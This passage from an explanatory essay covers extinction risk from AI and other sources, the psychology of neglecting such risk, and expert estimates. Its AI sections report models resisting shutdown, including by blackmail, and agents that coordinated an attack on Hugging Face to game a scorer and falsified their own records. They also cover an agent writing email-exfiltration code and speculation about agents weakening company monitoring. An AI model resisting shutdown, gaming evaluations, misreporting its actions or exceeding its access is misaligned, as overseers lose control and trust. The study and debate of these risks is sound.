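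Experiments have not settled the question. In 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude 4 threatened to expose a fictional supervisor's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2 per cent or less in two of these three, but only to 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. When the researchers said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate also fell to 2 per cent.

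Thorstad points out that Schlatter's experiment put nobody at risk and that most of the models rarely resisted being shut down. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated this resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models may have kept working because nobody had made clear that stopping mattered more than finishing their task.

Developers could also try to remove the motive. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple computer games to have no preference between a short run and a long one. This worked, but the agents also passed up harmless chances to keep playing and collect more coins. Thorstad calls such a loss of performance a "safety tax", and thinks researchers should find out how serious the problem is before deciding whether to accept it.

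### Extinction through indifference

The Xerces blue, a small butterfly, lived only among the coastal dunes of San Francisco. The city spread over the dunes, and nobody has seen the butterfly since the early 1940s. The builders had nothing against it, and most of them probably never knew it existed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. If it had no concern for people, it might treat their farms and cities much as the builders treated the dunes.

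The butterfly was easy to destroy because it lived in one small area, but people farm roughly 48 million square kilometres of land. To cause human extinction by taking that land, machines would have to take almost all of it. If they took 99 per cent, the rest could still feed about 82 million people at present yields.

Heat could reach everyone. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts. If machines got their energy from nuclear fusion and their use started at that level and grew by 10 per cent a year, after 67 years it would reach

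20 trillion × 1.1^67 ≈ 12,000 trillion watts

or about a tenth of the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by at least 6°C. Another 24 years of growth would warm it by nearly 50°C, and no one could live outdoors. The growth rate is invented and far above today's, but the example shows how an industry could kill everyone without anyone or anything intending it. It would also take most of a century, and people would notice long before the end. They would have to have lost the power to stop it already.

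A system might also have a reason to kill people directly, because they could switch it off or build a second system to compete with it. This reason would be strongest early on, while people could still do these things. Ryan Greenblatt argues that later, when people were no longer a threat, even a slight preference for keeping them alive might be enough to save them. People have shown this kind of concern for some animals. Americans almost exterminated the bison and then protected the survivors, and a conservation society is now named after the Xerces blue, an extinct butterfly.

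### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it with electricity, which changed the world over decades as factories and households reorganised around it. They distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A business tries new software on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, and a system that pursued its instructions to absurd lengths would fail at the minor jobs first. Companies can also limit the damage with familiar measures such as audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs.

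This objection applies to the last of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions, the setting in which people use a system. They agree that the danger depends heavily on what a system can access and what it has permission to do, but they warn that competition may push companies to relax these limits when safeguards are slow or expensive. Rendall and colleagues similarly fear a race between the United States and China in which each country neglects safety to stay ahead.

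Normal technologies have often become safe because people learned from accidents. Airlines became safer after crashes, which killed hundreds of people at a time and left wreckage for investigators to examine. The same process could make AI safe if early failures are small, visible and similar to later ones. The incidents of 2026 give some evidence about whether they are.

### The attack on Hugging Face

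In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when they attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate, and they published their account in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

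The test involved tens of thousands of agents, and some of their tasks were impossible by mistake. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack, though their written reasoning shows they recognised it as outside their task.

When the agents attacked another company, most of them were apparently trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They had already found a way to get the right answers by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had set up no such check.

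The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mainly trying to fool the scorer, although the same methods could have misled a human investigator.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material. They did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or what happened after 13 July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so its behaviour may not be typical of the models people use.

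The attack supports the first step of the argument from unintended aims. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skills, but many of the agents worked towards a passing score instead. The attack only partly supports the second step. The agents sought information, access and allies because these were useful, which fits the argument. But some deliberately ended their own runs early to gather information for the others, putting the shared project ahead of staying switched on.

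Both sides of the debate about normal technology can point to what happened next. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began watching its agents' written reasoning and actions more closely, which is how institutions are supposed to learn. But the activities leading up to the attack had begun in May, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack's peak ended. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems.

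### Misbehaviour and lasting aims

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects that within another six months leading agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. They could then bring newer models into it and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company handed them more and more of its work.

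A reader replied that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their task, and cooperated and concealed things because doing so helped. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise objects that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and obscures other important issues.

Neither reply makes the behaviour harmless, since the argument from unintended aims is about systems that try very hard to complete a task. But a system that cheats to pass a test may have no use for power after the test. To take over a company and then a country, it would have to pursue one aim through many different tasks over months or years, and hide that aim from people looking for it. The Hugging Face agents passed unfinished work to other agents, so their project continued after some of them had stopped. However, the project concerned a single evaluation, and most of the activity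 stopped after many of the agents' runs ended. Cotra accepts that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been.

Other incidents leave the same uncertainty. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, published in August, describes a British evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, a Polish news report, describes an October experiment in which a company called Trajectory Labs told agents never to give up and asked them for the answers to maths problems that did not exist. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and some pretended to be its staff. Trajectory Labs said it had used a Google model, but Epoch did not verify this. Because the company had ordered the agents to persist, the experiment is better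 evidence that they will break rules to follow an instruction than that they have aims of their own.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a case that is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task. According to Hindustan Times, an agent wrote programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions.

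The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to find out what motives led to their most serious incidents and how training produced those motives. Researchers could, for example, give the same model unrelated tasks and see whether it kept working towards the same hidden result. If it did, and continued to after retraining, that would be much stronger evidence of a lasting aim than another case of cheating would be.

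These incidents make loss of control more believable, because they show capable agents cooperating on a large scale against their makers' wishes. They are much weaker evidence about human extinction, because nobody died and no agent tried to harm people or showed that it could survive without them. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps.

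### Losing influence gradually

People might lose control even if no AI system ever turned against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, and customers with wages to spend. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has to keep enough of the population cooperative. If machines could fill these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have less reason to look after people.

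Each decision along the way could be sensible. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that didn't. Governments might try to protect jobs, but companies that profited from automation could use their wealth to oppose those efforts. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its voters, and AI would make voters easier to watch and influence. Kulveit and colleagues say that giving every AI system the aims its designers intended would not be enough to prevent this, because the designers and their employers would face the same pressures.

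People could become richer while this happened. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people receive 60 of them. Later it produces 10,000 units and people receive 1 per cent, or 100. They can buy more of anything whose price has stayed the same. But if demand from machines has raised the price of land a hundredfold, people can afford only a sixtieth as much land as before. Kulveit and colleagues call the fall in people's share relative disempowerment. They call it absolute when people can no longer afford food, energy or somewhere to live, and they think this could plausibly end in human extinction.

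States that live on oil provide a partial test of what happens when people lose economic importance. Oil made the rulers of Equatorial Guinea very rich while most of the population stayed poor. Norway saved much of its oil money in a public fund and remained a democracy. It already had strong institutions when it found oil, so what people do before they lose their importance may matter a great deal. But both countries still needed people to run, and an economy of machines might not.

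The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people in nearly every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that small losses of human autonomy could add up to a wider social failure. But they report one small sign that dependence can weaken people's skills. After several months of working with AI, doctors in one study were about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it.

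Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think people could lose influence this way, but say much less about how everyone would die. People who still owned land could grow food on it. Extinction would require markets or governments to take even that land, or machines to make it uninhabitable, after people had lost the means to resist.

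## Why is the possibility easy to overlook?

H. G. Wells blamed egotism for people's failure to take their own extinction seriously. Later writers have offered four more specific explanations. People judge how likely something is by what they can remember, and nobody remembers a human extinction. A much larger disaster doesn't worry them much more than a smaller one. Humanity has been dominant for so long that people feel secure, and they know the idea of its end mostly from fiction. Nobody makes money by preventing a rare loss that everyone would share. These explanations apply only if people overlook the danger, and recent polls about AI put that in doubt.

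### Nobody remembers an extinction

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, because common events are easier to recall than rare ones, but news and personal experience can distort it. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as diseases did, when diseases killed about 16 times as many. A later study found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each type of death.

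People can fail to prepare for disasters worse than the ones they remember. Those who live on flood plains often refuse insurance even when it is heavily subsidised, and the geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that the floods they remember limit how much damage they think is possible. Someone who lived through COVID-19 might similarly assume that no pandemic could be worse. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened.

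People don't put the chance of extinction close to zero, as they would if that were the whole explanation. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys of 185 Americans in 2022 and 143 Chinese people in 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction within about a century was 5 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. A separate survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk gave a median of 6 per cent.

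These were small online samples, and for many people "5 per cent" may mean little more than "unlikely". An earlier study found that only 3.1 per cent of participants expected extinction within 100 years. The two results are compatible, since someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance this century would still expect humanity to last longer. But people can evidently think an extinction is possible without having any memory of one.

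### How bad would extinction be?

People's concern often grows much more slowly than the size of a problem. In one experiment that Yudkowsky cites, three groups said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird covered in oil, whatever number they read. Researchers found a similar pattern with human lives. When they multiplied the supposed death rate from drinking water by 600, the amount people would pay to reduce the risk rose only fourfold.

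Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, used a question adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to test whether people see extinction as uniquely bad, meaning much worse even than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills 100 per cent. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, were then asked which difference was greater "in terms of badness", the one between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or the one between 80 and 100 per cent dying. Choosing the second counted as finding extinction uniquely bad.

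The samples were 1,251 British people, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Some participants read altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, people became sterile instead of dying. A third included a short reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. In a fourth, survivors' descendants would have a very long future, better than today in every way.

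| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, with a reminder about the future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| People die, and survival leads to an excellent future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

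The percentages are the shares of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the future that extinction would prevent. The American result for sterility fits this conclusion less well, because it was not clearly different from the result for the basic question.

However, the answers to the basic question don't show that people ignore numbers. In a world of 8.2 billion, killing 80 per cent would cause about 6.6 billion deaths, and killing everyone else would add 1.6 billion. Anyone who counts only deaths should find the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying much greater than the difference between 80 per cent and everyone dying, as most participants did. Half of the British participants kept this view even after reading the reminder about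 the future, so for them it may be a considered moral position.

People also rank extinction below many everyday problems. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to put eight social issues in order of importance, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. In an earlier sample, 63 per cent had agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority, but that statement did not make them choose between extinction and other issues. The median American in that sample said the chance of extinction this century would have to be 30 per cent for it to be the highest priority.

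Two experiments tried to change these priorities. In one, 1,000 Americans were asked how likely human extinction would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Half of them first considered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. This lowered their median answer for extinction to 9.5 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the other participants, but they were no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of problems such as healthcare. In the other experiment, a short course in multiplying the likelihood of a loss by its size also left priorities unchanged. People who took the course gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction than those who did not.

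These results make it unlikely that people rank extinction low simply because they have never compared the numbers. Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be fairly fixed, and that people might think relieving present suffering matters more than protecting the distant future.

### Long safety and familiar stories

A long period of safety can make people less careful. Yudkowsky cites research on dams and levees, which prevent most floods and so encourage people to build on land that a large flood can still reach. Suppose a river floods every 10 years and does 10 million dollars of damage each time, an average of 1 million a year. A levee reduces the floods to one every 50 years, but the new buildings raise the damage to 100 million per flood. The average loss doubles to 2 million a year.

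Human dominance might have a similar effect if people who rarely die of infections stopped preparing for them. But floods are only an analogy, and researchers would need to test directly whether feeling dominant makes people dismiss the risk of extinction. People are also partly right to take confidence from humanity's long survival, which is good evidence that wild animals and natural germs are unlikely to cause human extinction.

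The evidence about fiction's influence is mostly anecdotal. Yudkowsky noticed that journalists writing about AI often mention the *Terminator* films, about machines that try to exterminate humanity, almost as if they were historical events. He also suspects that words such as "extinction" put people in the frame of mind they use for novels and myths, so that people who would be horrified by a proposal to destroy Paris can calmly discuss the death of everyone.

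Fiction can also make a danger seem more likely than it is. A detailed story is often easier to believe, even though every added detail makes it less probable. In one study, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher figure, even though two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

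Of the four explanations, the idea that fiction makes dangers seem silly has the weakest support. If fiction mainly had this effect, people should neglect AI the most, since films have used it as a villain for decades, but polls show widespread fear of it. Mirror bacteria rarely appear in popular fiction and have received much less attention.

### Who would pay to prevent it?

Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, compares rare catastrophes with the overuse of shared resources, which economists call the tragedy of the commons. When too many boats fish the same waters, catches fall, and the owners can learn from this and agree on limits. Nobody can learn from human extinction this way, and Wiener considers this the best reason to act before a rare catastrophe has happened.

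He also argues that the law does too little to deter people from causing such disasters. A court can make a careless company pay for an oil spill, but the threat of damages deters much less when the harm would exceed everything the company owns, and not at all if no court would be left to award them.

Countries have a similar problem because they share the benefits of prevention. Suppose a disease-monitoring system would cost 10 billion dollars and be worth 100 billion to the world. A country with 4 per cent of the world's people would receive about 4 billion of the benefit. If it paid alone, it would lose 6 billion, even though the world would gain 90 billion. Voters also see the cost of prevention but not the disaster it prevented.

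People may also assume that others are already working to prevent extinction. In Coleman and colleagues' survey, the median American estimated that 2 per cent of the world's income goes towards reducing extinction risks, and thought it should be 11 per cent. Two per cent would be more than 2 trillion dollars a year, not far below the world's total military spending. Actual spending is almost certainly much lower.

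Low spending on prevention is neglect only if prevention is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risk, without special concern for distant generations. If they are right, governments are failing people alive now, and weak incentives explain that better than a failure to imagine the far future does.

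Some people do earn a living by working on these dangers. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that the American grantmaker Coefficient Giving has given more than 400 million dollars to work on AI and biological risks. It also supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which campaigns against mirror life. This funding is tiny compared with government budgets, but it gives some researchers and campaigners a financial reason to keep attention on the danger.

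### The mirror-life warning

The 38 scientists who warned about mirror bacteria on 12 December 2024 had the advantage of two Nobel laureates among them and a 299-page report to support their case. *The New York Times* ran a story the same day, and *The Guardian* published a similar one.

Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, had learned of the danger a few weeks earlier in a confidential briefing. She was horrified and expected a public outcry when the news came out. "It was shocking to me when nobody really noticed it," she told Zadeh. She wondered whether people's lives had become too chaotic, whether the danger was too big to deal with, or whether COVID-19 had something to do with it.

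COVID-19 complicates the explanation based on memory. Nearly everyone could remember a pandemic that had killed millions, which should have made a new microbial danger easier to imagine. But a mirror bacterium would not behave like a respiratory virus, and because none exists, reporters had no patient or outbreak to show.

Many people interested in engineered organisms knew little about mirror life. In October 2025, Zadeh attended a synthetic biology competition in Paris that drew about 5,000 visitors. At its only session on mirror life, most of the audience said they had barely or never heard the term, while about a third had read about it extensively. The audience had chosen to attend the session, so the general public probably knew even less.

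People may have stayed silent partly because they look to others to learn whether something is an emergency. In a well-known experiment, researchers let smoke seep into a room. When people were alone in the room, 75 per cent reported the smoke. In groups of three, someone reported it 38 per cent of the time. When two of the three were actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent of the real participants reported it. People who read about mirror life in December 2024 and saw nobody else reacting may have concluded that there was no emergency.

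Newspaper readers may also have judged the warning sensibly, since mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and readers could do almost nothing about them. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for measures to prevent the creation of mirror life, and several research funders and international bodies later took up the issue. The lack of an outcry shows that the public paid little attention, but the warning still reached many of the people who could act on it. Public pressure may matter more when governments decide whether to pass binding laws.

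Some specialists think the warning has received too much attention. Alexander Titus, who serves on an American national commission on biotechnology and security, told Zadeh that it distracts from biological threats that people can already measure. He accepts that dramatic warnings may be the only way to get money for biosecurity, but fears that the public will stop listening.

### Failed prophecies

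People have heard many warnings about the end of the world. Tens of thousands of followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. In 1910 newspapers reported a suggestion that gas from Halley's Comet might end all life, and traders sold pills as protection. Scientists have made mistakes too. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated in *Science* that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 if past growth continued, but growth began to slow within about ten years.

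Repeated failure is a good reason to distrust prophets. If 100 independent prophecies of extinction had each had a 10 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all of them would fail is

0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003

or about 1 in 38,000. The true chance for such prophecies must therefore be much lower than 10 per cent.

But the poor reputation of doomsday prophets should count against a warning only if people reached it in a similar way. Miller worked out his date from the Book of Daniel, whereas biologists can test whether immune cells respond to mirror molecules. Many prophets also weren't predicting extinction. Miller's followers, for example, expected to be saved. Coleman and colleagues point out that religious traditions often describe a terrible but temporary upheaval, and that the secular idea of human extinction dates only from the Enlightenment.

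Fear can also spread without much new evidence. In *Availability Cascades*, Kuran and Sunstein describe how talk about a risk makes it seem more plausible, which leads more people to talk about it. Campaigners can start this process deliberately. Sometimes the process draws attention to a real danger, but it can also make governments spend money on a small one because the public demands it. The availability heuristic can therefore lead people to exaggerate dangers as well as overlook them.

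### What people fear now

AI has had far more attention than mirror bacteria. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By September 2026 most Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In a survey of 2,064 adults for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly do so, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. In another poll that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival, although people worried much more about others using AI to do harm.

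The timing probably raised these figures. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and in early September a researcher had publicly left Anthropic because he feared that AI might wipe out humanity. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports. But the share who thought AI was harming society rose only from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. Although that question was not about extinction, the small change suggests that much of the concern predated the September news.

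Wiener expected experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, but that is no longer clearly true of AI. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic who is openly alarmed, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Seventeen per cent of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, which goes well beyond what his estimate implies and what the evidence supports.

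Worried people do not always support drastic measures. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk, but only 48 per cent wanted to pause AI development, so at least 15 per cent saw such a risk and did not support a pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. They may value its benefits, or doubt that a pause would work.

The evidence shows that people have overlooked some non-human agents but not others. The public has largely overlooked mirror bacteria, although a small number of scientists and officials have not. It has not overlooked AI, and some people exaggerate how certain the danger is. Few people worry that animals or natural germs will cause human extinction, and that lack of concern is mostly justified. Even people who worry about extinction rarely put preventing it ahead of problems they already face, and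 governments have little incentive to do so for them.

### Biases on both sides

A bias can explain why someone holds a belief without showing that the belief is false. A passenger may fear flying only because of a crash in the news, but their plane's engine could still be faulty. Another passenger may feel safe only because every earlier flight landed safely, and may be right.

Davies and Roy-Stang observe that attitudes to AI range from total support to total opposition. Each side can blame the other's opinion on bias. Believers in the danger can say that sceptics cannot imagine an extinction because they have never seen one, and sceptics can reply that films have led believers to overestimate the risk. Although Yudkowsky thinks the danger is real, he warns against arguing this way and advises critics to find their opponents' factual errors before discussing their psychology.

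## How much weight should an unprecedented danger carry?

No AI system or engineered organism has ever caused human extinction, so nobody can calculate the chance from past cases, and every published estimate depends on judgement. Estimates for AI range from almost zero to near certainty. They differ partly because they cover different outcomes and periods, and they often include futures in which people survive.

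### What the estimates measure

The best-known estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. As ÓhÉigeartaigh notes, Ord meant only to give the right order of magnitude, and a critic thinks his figure for engineered pandemics is too high. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had earlier called human extinction from an engineered organism extremely unlikely, though they did not rule it out.

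In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on such risks. Its report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* says that 169 people took part. Some were specialists in particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", people with a good record of short-term predictions. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but the two groups still finished far apart. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the specialists' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was six times the superforecasters'. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3 per cent among specialists and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. The tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

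The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a regular panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than a tenth of the world's people die within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate answers for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

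AI Impacts, a research group, asked more directly about extinction. In December 2024 it emailed 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. About 10 per cent replied, and the results came out in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the analysis covered 1,580 people. The main question was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. The mean was 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

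| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate (median for groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| AI Impacts respondents, 2024 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | None | 10% |
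| Panel experts, 2026, slow AI progress | AI kills more than a tenth of people | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid AI progress | AI kills more than a tenth of people | 2100 | 10% |

The figure 10 per cent appears three times in the table, with a different meaning each time. A researcher who answered 10 per cent to AI Impacts might think extinction has a 1 per cent chance and disempowerment 9 per cent. A catastrophe that barely met the panel's definition would leave about 7.4 billion people alive.

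Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But a financial loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as catastrophic, and Hurricane Katrina caused more damage than that in 2005.

Wording also affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5 per cent for the main question in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Another group, asked only about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent, although one kind of disaster cannot be more likely than all kinds together. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the variants are a useful check, since every version produced a median of 5 or 10 per cent. That agreement supports the claim that many researchers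 think the risk is substantial, but it does not support any particular figure.

Estimates also depend on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked the audience a similar question, and the median answer fell between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former employees of AI companies, including Geoffrey Irving, who put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda, who said at least 10 per cent. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample. The AI Impacts survey, by contrast, probably includes too few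 staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less.

The public's answers are hard to compare with any of these. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults polled by YouGov in October 2025 said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, but "somewhat likely" could mean 20 per cent to one person and 70 per cent to another.

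### Why experts disagree

Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. Researchers who answered the main AI Impacts question in 2023 gave figures from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). To find where such disagreements begin, Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI since 2018 (*Why They Disagree*, 2026).

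They used AI models to break each guest's argument into its premises, pair optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and look for premises that could not both be true. A root disagreement was one that would remain even if the two sides settled all the others. On average, 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26 per cent about what will happen, 19 per cent about present facts and only 11 per cent about values.

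The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both think extinction would be unacceptable, and they largely agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about whether people can keep future AI under control. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, giving people time to develop countermeasures, and he thinks good AI systems will help defend against bad ones. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that control would require complex software to stay free of errors for a century or more, and that a single failure might leave nobody to correct it.

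The study draws on guests of one podcast, who are not a representative sample of experts, and most of the people it compares never debated each other. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of the 200 extracted arguments they checked, but this check did not cover how the models classified disagreements. However, Koçak and colleagues point out that an earlier project, in which small groups of opposing experts talked for months and barely moved closer to agreement, also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and causes.

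If the disagreement were mainly about values, more evidence would do little to resolve it. Evidence can help resolve disagreements about forecasts and causes, though some of it may arrive too late to be useful.

### Forecasts without a track record

Sceptics object that nobody has ever predicted human extinction correctly, so nobody has shown any skill at it. A correct forecast couldn't demonstrate that skill either, because no one would be left to check it. A good record of forecasting elections or wars doesn't prove that a person can judge an event unlike any before it.

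Forecasters' answers to shorter-term questions can still show whether they understand the steps that might lead to extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had been resolved, and specialists and superforecasters had done about equally well on them overall. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. For example, AI models reached scores on a competition mathematics test that specialists had given about a 21 per cent chance and superforecasters about 9 per cent.

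Progress may still be faster than forecasters expect. In the spring of 2026, the panel's median forecasts were that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert between three and four hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a model had reached three hours and six minutes by 8 May.

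These results are a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on AI improving slowly. They are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would try to kill people or could succeed. Someone who expected AI to progress rapidly and developers to keep control would have predicted the test scores well.

A government that puts no number on the chance of a danger must still decide how much to spend on it. If it spends nothing, it is acting as if the chance were too small to matter, and it has no track record to support that judgement either.

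### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A stranger with no weapon asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a thousand times the money tomorrow. You refuse because you think the chance that he will is less than one in a million. He then promises a trillion times the money. If you decide by multiplying the reward by its probability, he can always name a reward large enough to make you hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness justifies religious belief. Sceptics worry that talk of extinction works the same way, because the loss is so large that any chance of it could justify anything.

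The comparison fails for the estimates in the table because a 1 per cent chance is not tiny. People insure their houses against fires that are much less likely. The loss is also limited if one counts only the people now alive. A one in a trillion chance of killing 8.2 billion people amounts to less than a hundredth of one expected death, which would justify almost no spending.

The worry is much more serious when someone counts all the people who might ever live. If there could be 10^16 of them, reducing the risk by one in a trillion would be worth

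10^16 × 10^−12 = 10,000

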